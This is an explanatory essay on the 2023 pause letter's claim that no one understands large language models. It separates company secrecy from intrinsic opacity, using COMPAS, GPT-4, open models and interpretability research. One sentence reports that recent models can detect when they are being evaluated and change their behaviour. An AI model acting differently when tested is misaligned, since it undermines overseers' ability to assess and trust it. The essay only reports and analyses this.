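# The 2023 claim that "not even their creators" understand large language models

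## The 2023 pause letter and how a language model is made

The claim that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful AI systems comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technologies. Company leaders, researchers and journalists made much the same claim that year. The letter was aimed mainly at large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a program writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

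The claim that "not even their creators" understand large language models could mean two things. One is secrecy, where a company knows how its model works but won't tell anyone. The other is intrinsic opacity, where nobody can explain how the model produces its answers, including the company, even with access to every file. A company could end its secrecy by publishing what it knows, but that wouldn't give anyone an explanation the company itself lacks.

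### The letter

The institute dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Most newspapers covered the letter on 29 March. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, the institute explained that somebody had shared the embargoed text on social media too early and that pranksters had added false names to the list of signatories. It also said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it, so very few signatories can say what its writers intended.

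The institute asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue. Writing in *Fortune*, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute counted 27,565 on 5 May and more than 30,000 by 21 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

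Three passages in the letter touch on opacity. The best known is the claim about creators. In the second, the institute asked labs to step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Emergent capabilities are skills that appear in larger models and that nobody foresaw from smaller ones. In the third, the institute said research should instead aim to make today's systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

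The letter has five footnotes, and they all support other statements:

- Twelve books and papers back the claim that AI poses profound risks.
- Press interviews with the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind show that the labs admit as much.
- Two papers on GPT-4 support the remark that AI is becoming "human-competitive".
- The OECD's AI principles serve as a precedent for demanding safe systems.
- A short list of restricted technologies, human cloning among them, shows that society has hit pause before.

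The sentence about creators has no note, and the FAQ does not explain it. The institute's closest remark there is that nobody wins by launching "super-powerful, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable AI systems". This repeats the points about prediction and control, qualifying the second with "potentially", but omits understanding.

The claim has no footnote, which doesn't make it false. The institute may have thought it too familiar to need support. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, later wrote that for decades the conventional wisdom had held these models to be inscrutable "black boxes". But without a footnote, a reader in 2023 had only the claim's wording to judge it by, and some of that wording is ambiguous.

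"Black box" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, it describes the position of an outside auditor who can query a system but cannot inspect its internals. Access to the files would solve that problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses the same phrase for something researchers still have to open up to learn why AI systems do what they do, and the files alone would not be enough for that. "Transparent" also has two meanings. The letter applies it to systems, alongside "interpretable", which suggests internals that people can follow. In the FAQ, the institute hoped that a joint pause would encourage "transparency and cooperation" among the labs, which reads more naturally as a wish for openness between companies.

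The sentence about creators is less ambiguous than either word, because it includes the aside "not even their creators". OpenAI can withhold the size of GPT-4 from the public but not from itself, so if the aside means anything, it has to mean intrinsic opacity. Yet three weeks later *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's follow-up paper for lawmakers, opened with a quotation about secrecy. In it Catelijne Muller, a European policy adviser, complained that companies train and build these systems "behind closed doors". The institute evidently cared about both problems and did not take much trouble to distinguish them.

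### Why people signed

For most signatories, there is no way to tell whether they signed because of this sentence, but two MIT students asked some of the earliest about their reasons. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories in person. They report over 50,000 signatures in under two months, which doesn't match the institute's own count. It was a course paper with a small sample of people who chose to reply, though the interviewees approved how the paper represented them.

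Hardly any of the signatories who answered expected a pause, and several had a low opinion of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents signed anyway, to give cautious companies some cover, to alert regulators, or to get the public to pay attention. Their worries included disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large firms.

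Struckman and Kupiec thought the signatories' answers had a common root, which was close to the letter's sentence about creators. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, told them that models such as GPT-4 are so hard to interpret that "we have often no idea what they're doing". Barry Bentley of the Cardiff School of Technologies objected that nobody could scrutinise the reasoning inside them. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist at Örebro University, said that people were building systems too complex for them to understand and control. So a number of signatories did believe something like the sentence about creators. It is less certain that this belief moved them to sign, because the common root was the students' own way of organising the answers, and other signatories wanted things that had little to do with a network's inner workings. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted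 regulators to be able to examine the training data and the way a company trains its model, which a company could allow by handing over its records.

Part of the students' evidence for the common root is also weaker than it looks. They recount Russell asking Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own, and Bubeck answering, "We have no idea." They describe Bubeck as a senior OpenAI employee, but he worked at Microsoft, whose researchers had spent months testing GPT-4. His answer is therefore not quite an admission by one of the model's creators.

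The two scientists whom the institute consulted are better witnesses to what the letter meant, and they stress different things. In Business Today's interview *'We do not understand how these systems work'*, Russell said his reason for signing was simple and gave the words quoted in the headline. On a World Economic Forum podcast he gave another reason, that regulation needed time to catch up, though he also spoke of systems "whose internal operations we don't understand". His testimony to the US Senate later that year is more exact. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) summarises him as saying that many current systems are opaque "in the sense that their internal principles of operation are unknown", meaning that nobody knows them, not just that they are unpublished.

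In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio also wanted time to understand the systems better, but he was more concerned about the speed of development, political manipulation and the concentration of power. He also feared that competition would make companies abandon the openness they had built up over a decade of research. Other signatories had quite different concerns. Half a year later, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent signatory, was still complaining that no major company had committed to openness about its training data or revealed enough about its designs.

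### How developers make a language model

The creators of a language model do less than the word "creators" in the letter suggests. They make three main choices: the architecture, the data and the training objective. The architecture is the layout of the network's calculations. It sets how the network turns words into numbers, which numbers it multiplies and adds, in what order, and through how many layers. The data is an enormous collection of text. The training objective is at first just to predict the next word.

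They do not choose the weights, also known as parameters. These are the numbers the network multiplies its inputs by at each step, and they determine its output. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave completely differently. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell described a language model as an enormous circuit with perhaps a trillion of these adjustable numbers. (For GPT-4 that is a guess, as OpenAI has not published the figure.) The weights start out random, and the network produces gibberish. Training then adjusts them a little at a time.

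A toy network with a single weight is enough to show how. Suppose it has just read the word "happy" and has to choose between two next words, "birthday" and "Monday". The network represents "happy" by the number 2. It multiplies 2 by its weight to get a score for "birthday", while the score for "Monday" stays fixed at 0. The weight happens to start at −0.5, so "birthday" scores −1. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

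probability of "birthday" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 1 / (1 + e^1) ≈ 0.27

The network therefore gives "Monday" 73 percent and guesses wrong, because the next word in the training text is "birthday". Ideally it would have given "birthday" a probability of 1, so it fell short by 0.73. The training rule multiplies this shortfall by the input, 2, and by a small step size that the developer has picked, here 0.1:

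change in the weight = 0.1 × 0.73 × 2 ≈ 0.146

The weight moves up from −0.5 to about −0.354. Given "happy" again, the network now assigns "birthday" a probability of 33 percent, which is still wrong, but less so than before. After four such corrections, the weight is about 0.012, and "birthday" is narrowly the most likely next word.

The developer of this toy model wrote the formula, picked the step size and supplied the text, but nobody picked the weight's final value of 0.012. If the text had also contained "happy Monday" a few times, each occurrence would have pushed the weight back down, and the final value would have been different.

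A real network does this with all its weights together. After a batch of guesses, the training program works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the better direction and repeats the process over a vast amount of text. In an interview with Business Today, Russell guessed at 20 to 30 trillion words for GPT-4. The interview also quotes him as describing the changes to the parameters as "random", which is misleading. The starting values are random, and training involves some chance in the order of the text, but the program calculates each change from the errors, just as in the toy. So chance isn't why the result is hard to understand. Somebody with a complete log of the training run could trace how any weight got its final value and still not know what that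 weight does.

In the toy example, the weight is easy to interpret because a positive value favours "birthday" and a negative value favours "Monday". Individual weights in a real network can't be read this way. Each one is used in predictions about recipes, court rulings and computer code, and its effect depends on many other weights.

Once the network predicts text well, companies usually train it further on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and the training program shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell compared this to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping that the dog improves. The people ranking the answers don't decide how the network produces them, and the result is again a large set of numbers that nobody wrote.

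OpenAI's engineers can open the file of weights and record every intermediate number that the network computes on its way to an answer. Struckman and Kupiec therefore made a common mistake when they wrote that developers "can only see the inputs and outputs" of their models. That describes an outsider typing into ChatGPT. The engineers can see the whole calculation, but they don't have an explanation of what it means.

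Russell mentioned an example from OpenAI's own website, in which GPT-4 tells the story of Cinderella in 26 words that begin with the successive letters of the alphabet. Its developers know the architecture, the data and the objective, but they didn't write a routine for this task, and what they know doesn't reveal how the model does it. It might work out the awkward letters in advance, for example, or choose each word as it comes. There must be some procedure in the weights, since the model does the task. Finding such procedures is the aim of a separate research field, mechanistic interpretability, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* introduces as an attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, does this work at Anthropic on models that the company itself trained.

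## Company secrecy and a network's own opacity

Olah has access to the files of Anthropic's models, but he still has to work out what the numbers in them mean. Reporters, by contrast, couldn't find out how many parameters GPT-4 has because OpenAI, which knew the figure, wouldn't disclose it.

The reporter ran into company secrecy, while Olah's problem is that the network itself is opaque. A third kind of ignorance, easy to mistake for either, concerns unexamined facts, which a developer could find out from its own records but has not checked.

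A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that parts of BIG-bench, a large public set of tests for language models, were accidentally included in the training data. The company's researchers discovered this when they checked the training text for overlaps with their tests, and they dropped BIG-bench from the results. Before that check, OpenAI wasn't hiding the overlap, because it didn't know about it. The company could find the overlap by searching its own files, without understanding how the network worked internally.

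### The disclosure test

Giving a competent outsider all of a developer's documents, datasets and weights would remove some kinds of ignorance about a model but not others. The outsider could look up the number of parameters in GPT-4, but would understand how it tells Cinderella in alphabetical order no better than OpenAI's engineers already do. The BIG-bench overlap is an in-between case. The outsider wouldn't learn of it just by receiving the files, but would know how to search for it and could expect a definite answer.

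The test applies to one question at a time. A single model can have a secret size, an unexamined dataset and a way of producing sentences that nobody can explain, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is secret or opaque.

The words "by itself" matter because published files may let other people start research that ends in an explanation. In that case the explanation comes from the research, which uses the files. *Seeing without knowing*, an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency, criticises the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works.

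### Burrell's and Creel's divisions

The outsider in the test has to be competent because a system can also be opaque to someone who lacks technical skill. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the technology scholar Jenna Burrell divided opacity into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and an opacity inherent in machine learning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls the same three intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

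Technical illiteracy means being unable to read code even when you have it. A defendant who received the full source code behind a risk score might still not understand it, but the code would be neither secret nor beyond human understanding, and hiring a statistician would solve the problem. Without this category, every program would count as intrinsically opaque to most of the public under the disclosure test.

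Burrell traced the inherent kind of opacity to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people reason. Training only reduces the network's error and does not select for steps that a person could put into words. Knowing statistics or having written the training program doesn't help someone understand those steps.

Burrell's division does not cover facts that nobody has examined. The BIG-bench overlap was not a secret, OpenAI's staff did not lack technical knowledge, and the mathematics of training was not the cause. The philosopher Kathleen Creel's division in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) is more useful for that kind of ignorance.

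Creel sets aside both concealment and illiteracy and looks only at opacity that troubles "skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". That is the group the Future of Life Institute had in mind with its aside about creators. For such people, Creel argues, a computer system can be transparent in three ways:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the general rules that take it from an input to an output.
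- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it until a team ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that nobody had known about.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the code will reveal that.

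Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who has a small neural network's weights and input can follow every neuron's response through to the output, and so knows in one sense how the network carries out its algorithm. But this doesn't tell them why the answer came out right or how much each neuron contributed, so they still lack functional transparency.

In a footnote, Creel adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. In the "happy birthday" example, the first is the rule for correcting the weight, which the developer wrote. The second is whatever the finished network does with its weights. So whether an engineer at OpenAI can truthfully claim to understand "the algorithm" can depend on which one the engineer means.

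Many unexamined facts are gaps in run transparency. Creel describes how Google researchers had an image-recognition network generate pictures of what it had learned to recognize as a dumbbell. The pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers guessed that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. They could have learned this by going through the training photographs, but they had no reason to look until they saw the arms.

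On a rival view, unexamined facts and intrinsic opacity differ mostly in the resources needed to investigate them. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrasing the philosopher Paul Humphreys, describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps of a process in the time a decision-maker has. Such ignorance is practical, and how much of it to accept depends on the value of the output and the resources needed to check it, though the post leaves room for a kind that isn't practical. If all opacity were practical, searching the training text and explaining the weights would differ only in the resources they required.

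Part of the difficulty is the time that checking takes. Creel points out that checking a long computation by hand could take more than a human lifetime, so a process that is traceable in principle may be opaque in practice. But Creel also argues that even a person who had verified every step might not see how the steps together produce the result. OpenAI knew what to search for and what would count as finding the BIG-bench overlap, whereas nobody had a procedure that was sure to end in an explanation of the Cinderella story, however much effort went into it.

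### COMPAS: secret but simple

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, keeps the calculation private. Experts built COMPAS through years of sociological study. It is not a learned model, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, although it comes up so often in arguments about algorithms that it is easy to mistake for one like GPT-4. According to its documentation, the score for violent crime is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and a few subscores for matters such as a history of violence.

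Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that people first arrested at their current age, with nothing else counting against them, should get the lowest possible score for that age. According to the documentation, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The researchers concluded that COMPAS probably does not treat age as its documentation describes, and that the news organisation ProPublica had made a mistaken assumption about age in its analysis of racial bias in COMPAS. They couldn't confirm either conclusion, because only the designers of COMPAS can check a guess against the real formula.

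So COMPAS is a clear case of secrecy, which disclosure would resolve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, likewise calls the barrier legal, since any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if the company allowed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had no such access when it ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep using the score, as long as it came with written warnings and did not decide the sentence. If the program really departs from its documentation, even equivant may never have noticed.

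COMPAS is also known for how little its secret formula seems to achieve. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula with two inputs, age and the number of past convictions, did about as well. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, the two-input formula did slightly better, and untrained volunteers whom the researchers recruited online averaged 62 percent.

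Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* made two objections. Dressel and Farid had said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but according to equivant the risk score uses six, and the rest of the questionnaire assesses a defendant's needs. Equivant also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their formula on the same data, which would make the formula look more accurate than it was, though the company had not yet seen that data. Dressel and Farid replied, in an email that appears in a report on the AI Incident Database, that the number of inputs made no difference to their finding about accuracy. The dispute over that number arose because the COMPAS formula is secret, and equivant could end it by publishing the formula.

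The two-variable formula doesn't show how COMPAS works, because two scores can each be right 65 percent of the time and be wrong about different people. A defendant who wants to know why COMPAS rated them a high risk can't find out from another formula, even an equally accurate one. But the result does suggest that courts could drop the secret score and lose little accuracy. Rudin and colleagues argue this at length, citing models so simple that a judge could memorise them. Critics of GPT-4 couldn't propose a similar replacement in 2023, because nobody could write out a short formula that did what it did.

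### Pythia and OLMo: published but opaque

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. OLMo is a later family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both groups published their models' weights, training data and code, so somebody has carried out the disclosure test for these models.

Publicly releasing a model's files answers many questions about it. Anybody can look up how many parameters a Pythia model has, and anybody with enough computing power can search its training data for a given exam question. But although the public now has the same files as the developers, both still largely lack an explanation of how the model composes a sentence. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), a theoretical study of how networks learn to add, says it remained hard to fully understand how large language models do even a simple kind of addition.

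Rost reaches a similar conclusion about the most capable systems, for a different reason. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this. That may well be right, but it mixes a model's opacity with its ability to behave differently under evaluation. Pythia is a clearer example of opacity, because its weights are hard to explain whether or not its behaviour changes when it is tested.

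### GPT-4: secret and opaque

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is 98 pages long, and a few lines of it describe how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company declined to give more detail about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computation, how it built the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share further technical details with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

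The report gives competition and safety side by side as reasons for the secrecy, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition mattered more at the time. In Kahn's *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (2023), he explained the secrecy mainly by saying that "it is simply a competitive environment", and said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. A few weeks afterwards, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether safety or money had been behind the decision. Sutskever answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He also considered OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake, telling The Verge, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," in remarks that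 Fortune (2023) quoted.

A company can only withhold what it knows. OpenAI's list of omissions consists of facts about how its staff built the model, which they knew or could look up. Kahn's list of what they withheld in interviews is similar but adds the carbon footprint. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, calls this sort of withholding "strategic" opacity and distinguishes it from the "inherent" opacity of complex models. Neither list includes an explanation of how GPT-4's weights produce its answers. If OpenAI had published every item, GPT-4 would still have lacked that explanation, as Pythia does.

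In conversation, the company's secrecy and the network's opacity were hard to tell apart. Kahn asked how OpenAI had got GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, and Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Kahn thought some of Sutskever's phrases, including the one about a recipe for magic, seemed designed to avoid a serious discussion of the model's inner workings. Two colleagues were more forthcoming. Ryan Lowe described about six months of further training, which included human feedback, extra examples of accurate answers and conversations generated by GPT-4 itself. Jakub Pachocki said the model's larger size and training set seemed to be part of the reason for the improvement.

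Lowe was describing the recipe, and OpenAI could have published all of it. Pachocki was more tentative. He knew that the model was bigger and made fewer mistakes, but he didn't say what had changed inside it, and publishing the recipe wouldn't have revealed that. A reader of the interview can't easily tell which gaps in these answers OpenAI could have filled.

### Modular addition: neither secret nor opaque

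The remaining case is a network that does only one kind of arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In the best-known version, the clock has 113 hours. The network learned a method that the researchers hadn't programmed, and they worked out what it was.

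It turned out to use rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle of 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420, which is one full turn and 60 degrees over, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 270 and 150 degrees, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by subtracting that answer's angle from the sum of the two angles and taking the cosine of the difference. The right answer, 2, leaves a difference of zero and scores 1. A nearby answer such as 3 scores 0.87, while 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

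On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, which is almost the same. The network separates them by running several rotations at once, at different speeds. On a rotation that turns 40 times as far for each hour, for example, a neighbour's score drops to about −0.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation against the weights and the intermediate numbers, then deleted chosen parts of the calculation to test whether the network depended on them as the explanation implied. They describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. The follow-up paper *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the result a little more cautiously, as strong evidence of a "completely understandable algorithm".

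The researchers had trained the network themselves and had every number in it, but they didn't know how it added until they did this work. Their explanation ended the network's intrinsic opacity without any new disclosure. Such opacity therefore needn't be permanent, because it depends on what people have managed to explain so far.

The result doesn't automatically apply even to similar networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work in which other networks learned modular addition by a method called "pizza" instead of the original "clock" method. Some networks used more than one method in parallel. A developer who has explained one network may have to start again with the next, even when both only do modular addition.

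### Who the creators' aside leaves out

When the Future of Life Institute wrote "not even their creators", it can't have meant company secrecy, since GPT-4's creators already knew its secrets. It can't have meant technical illiteracy either, since few people read this kind of code better than those who wrote it. That leaves intrinsic opacity and two other ways in which creators can fail to understand what they have made.

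The creators may each know only a part. OpenAI as a company knew how GPT-4 was built, but that doesn't mean any one employee did. In Creel's example, a climate model joins separate programs for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and over the years programmers add local fixes that no theory accounts for, so perhaps no single person understands the whole. On this reading, the institute's claim could be true of GPT-4 even if each piece of the model was fully understood by someone.

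If the people who designed GPT-4's architecture, gathered its data and ran its training had pooled their notes, they could have reconstructed how the company made it. They still would not have found the procedure for the Cinderella story, because none of them had written one. Knowledge divided among many people is also a poor reason for alarm, since most large engineering projects work that way and the institute did not ask for a pause on those.

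Facts that nobody has checked are a more awkward objection, because the creators don't know them even collectively, so the phrase "not even their creators" fits. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the BIG-bench overlap until they ran their check. A developer's surprise at a model's skill may therefore show only that nobody had searched the training data, as critics said in 2023 about a Google model that had supposedly learned Bengali by itself.

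The institute wrote that no one *can* understand these systems. That wording fits unexamined facts less well, because a developer can by definition find those out. Together, "can" and the aside "not even their creators" point to intrinsic opacity. But this reading relies heavily on one word in an open letter, and anyone who thinks opacity depends on the resources a search requires could reply that no one can carry out a search that requires more resources than anyone has.

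OpenAI's secrecy also left room for doubt about whether the claim was true. It published so little about GPT-4 that an outsider in March 2023 couldn't rule out that it had an unpublished explanation of how the model worked. Published models make this unlikely. Researchers anywhere could study Pythia, which is the same general kind of network, and they couldn't explain how it wrote its sentences. To explain the much larger GPT-4, OpenAI would have needed to be far ahead of the whole field in interpretability, and it would have had to let its chief scientist talk about magic despite having an explanation.

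## What "understand" meant

The letter uses the single word "understand" for several kinds of knowledge, and whether OpenAI's engineers understood GPT-4 in March 2023 depends on the kind in question. They had the program that does the network's calculations, and they knew how they had trained it. They couldn't have explained, step by step, how it finds a rhyme, or why it gave one particular user a wrong date.

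### Five things a developer might understand

The simplest part of a language model to understand is its arithmetic. Much of the model consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, called its activation. In a common design, the neuron passes on zero if the total is negative. A neuron that receives 3 and 1, and has weights of 2 and −4, computes 3 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 2. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is well above zero. A schoolchild could check any of these sums, and developers in 2023 understood them completely.

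They also understood the training method. The rule that corrects the weights was in the textbooks, and OpenAI's staff knew what they had added to it, even if they wouldn't disclose it.

It is harder to explain why training works so well. The correction rule reduces the network's errors on examples it has already seen, and a network could manage that by memorising them. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that this is possible. Image-recognition networks were given thousands of pictures with random labels, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and they learned the labels anyway. Since the labels followed no rule, the networks must have memorised them. Yet networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the correct labels, did well on pictures they had never seen. Neither the size of the network nor the training rule explains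 the difference. By 2023 researchers had several partial theories but had not agreed on one. Developers relied on their experience that larger models trained on more text generally made fewer errors.

A developer might also want to know the procedures that the trained weights carry out, such as how the model adds or keeps track of who is speaking in a story. Researchers knew little about this. They had worked out a few procedures in small networks, such as one that adds by rotation, but nobody had published anything comparable for GPT-4.

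Finally, "understand" could mean knowing why a model gave a particular answer. General knowledge isn't enough for this, just as a mechanic who knows how engines work still has to open the bonnet to find out why a car won't start. In 2023 engineers could inspect the whole calculation behind an answer, but they usually couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Asking the model was no substitute, because it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and that explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

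Anthropic stated the position most clearly in October 2023, when it announced a study of a small language model. "We understand the math of the trained network exactly," the company wrote, but "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see." Its staff could inspect every number in the network, so their lack of understanding came from the network's intrinsic opacity, not from secrecy.

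So the letter's sentence is false about the arithmetic and the training method, and close to true about procedures and reasons. It also goes further than Anthropic did. The institute wrote that no one *can* understand, while Anthropic wrote that it *didn't*, which leaves open the possibility of finding out.

### OpenAI's test of 307,200 neurons

Five months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had put a rough number on how much of a model's insides it could explain. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to study GPT-2, a much smaller model that the company had released in 2019. Researchers had until then inspected neurons by hand, which is hopeless for networks with billions of weights. Nick Cammarata had the idea of giving the job to GPT-4. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

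1. GPT-4 received short passages of text with the neuron's activation marked beside each word, and wrote a brief explanation of what made the neuron fire.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some passages without the activations, and guessed how strongly the neuron would fire on each word.
3. A program compared the guesses with the real activations. If the two rose and fell together perfectly, the explanation scored 1. If they had nothing to do with each other, it scored about 0.

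Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires only on the names of months. On the six words "She left in March for Rome", its activations might be 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. From the explanation "names of months", GPT-4 might guess exactly these numbers, which would score 1. From the vaguer explanation "times and places", it might guess 8 for "Rome" as well. The score is a correlation, which divides the amount by which the two lists vary together by the amount each varies on its own:

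score = 42.7 / √(53.3 × 85.3) ≈ 0.63

One wrong word in six therefore lowers this explanation's score well below 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered an explanation to cover most of what made a neuron fire strongly.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The technique also worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

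But a low score could mean either that what the neuron does has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4 certainly missed some descriptions. Its explanations were worse than people's, scores rose when the researchers had it generate counterexamples and revise, and they found interesting neurons that it failed to explain. The study is good evidence of what OpenAI could explain automatically in May 2023, but much weaker evidence of what anyone could ever explain.

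A high score also had limits, which the researchers acknowledged. The explanations covered what makes a neuron fire but not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the network to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Fires on full stops" would score well in both cases. Since each explanation described only a correlation, it could also fail on text unlike the text GPT-4 had been given. So even the thousand or so successful explanations fell far short of showing how GPT-2 writes a sentence.

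### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many of the neurons that GPT-4 couldn't explain may have had no single explanation. Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

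Most researchers favoured an explanation called superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them. For example, a network with four neurons could keep track of four subjects if it gave each its own neuron. But there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so it could track six subjects by giving each its own pair. Korean text might make neurons 1 and 2 fire, citations 1 and 3, and HTTP requests 1 and 4. Anyone who studied neuron 1 by itself would be baffled to see it fire for all three subjects, even though each pair has a clear meaning.

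The scheme becomes ambiguous when a passage contains two subjects at once. If all four neurons fire, the subjects could be 1-2 and 3-4, 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3. The scheme therefore works only if subjects seldom appear together, which is true of most subjects, such as Korean text and HTTP requests.

If superposition is right, researchers should look for combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. Anthropic's researchers did this for one 512-neuron layer of a small model. They trained a second network to rebuild the layer's activations from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. They called these patterns features and got more than 4,000 from the 512 neurons. Some stood for DNA sequences, others for legal language, Hebrew text or nutrition statements.

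Anthropic had a person score features and neurons for how interpretable they were, without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. The features also did better in a test much like OpenAI's, in which one language model described a feature and another predicted its activations from the description. When the researchers activated a feature artificially, the model's output changed in the way they expected, so the features seemed to cause the model's behaviour as well as describe it.

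The researchers chose how many features to look for, so 4,000 isn't a fact about the model in the way that 512 is. When they looked for fewer, they got a coarser picture of the same layer. They were still optimistic, and wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering and no longer science.

Later work has made this look too hopeful. Each of Anthropic's features is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of activations, and the method assumes that adding more of the mixture means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a counterexample, a direction that steered a common language model towards four different tasks depending only on how much of it was added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for a third task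 unrelated to either. Hewitt trained these directions on purpose, so they don't prove that the features in Anthropic's study behaved in the same way. But they do mean that if a feature changes the output as expected at one strength, that isn't enough to establish what the feature stands for.

### Following single answers through Claude

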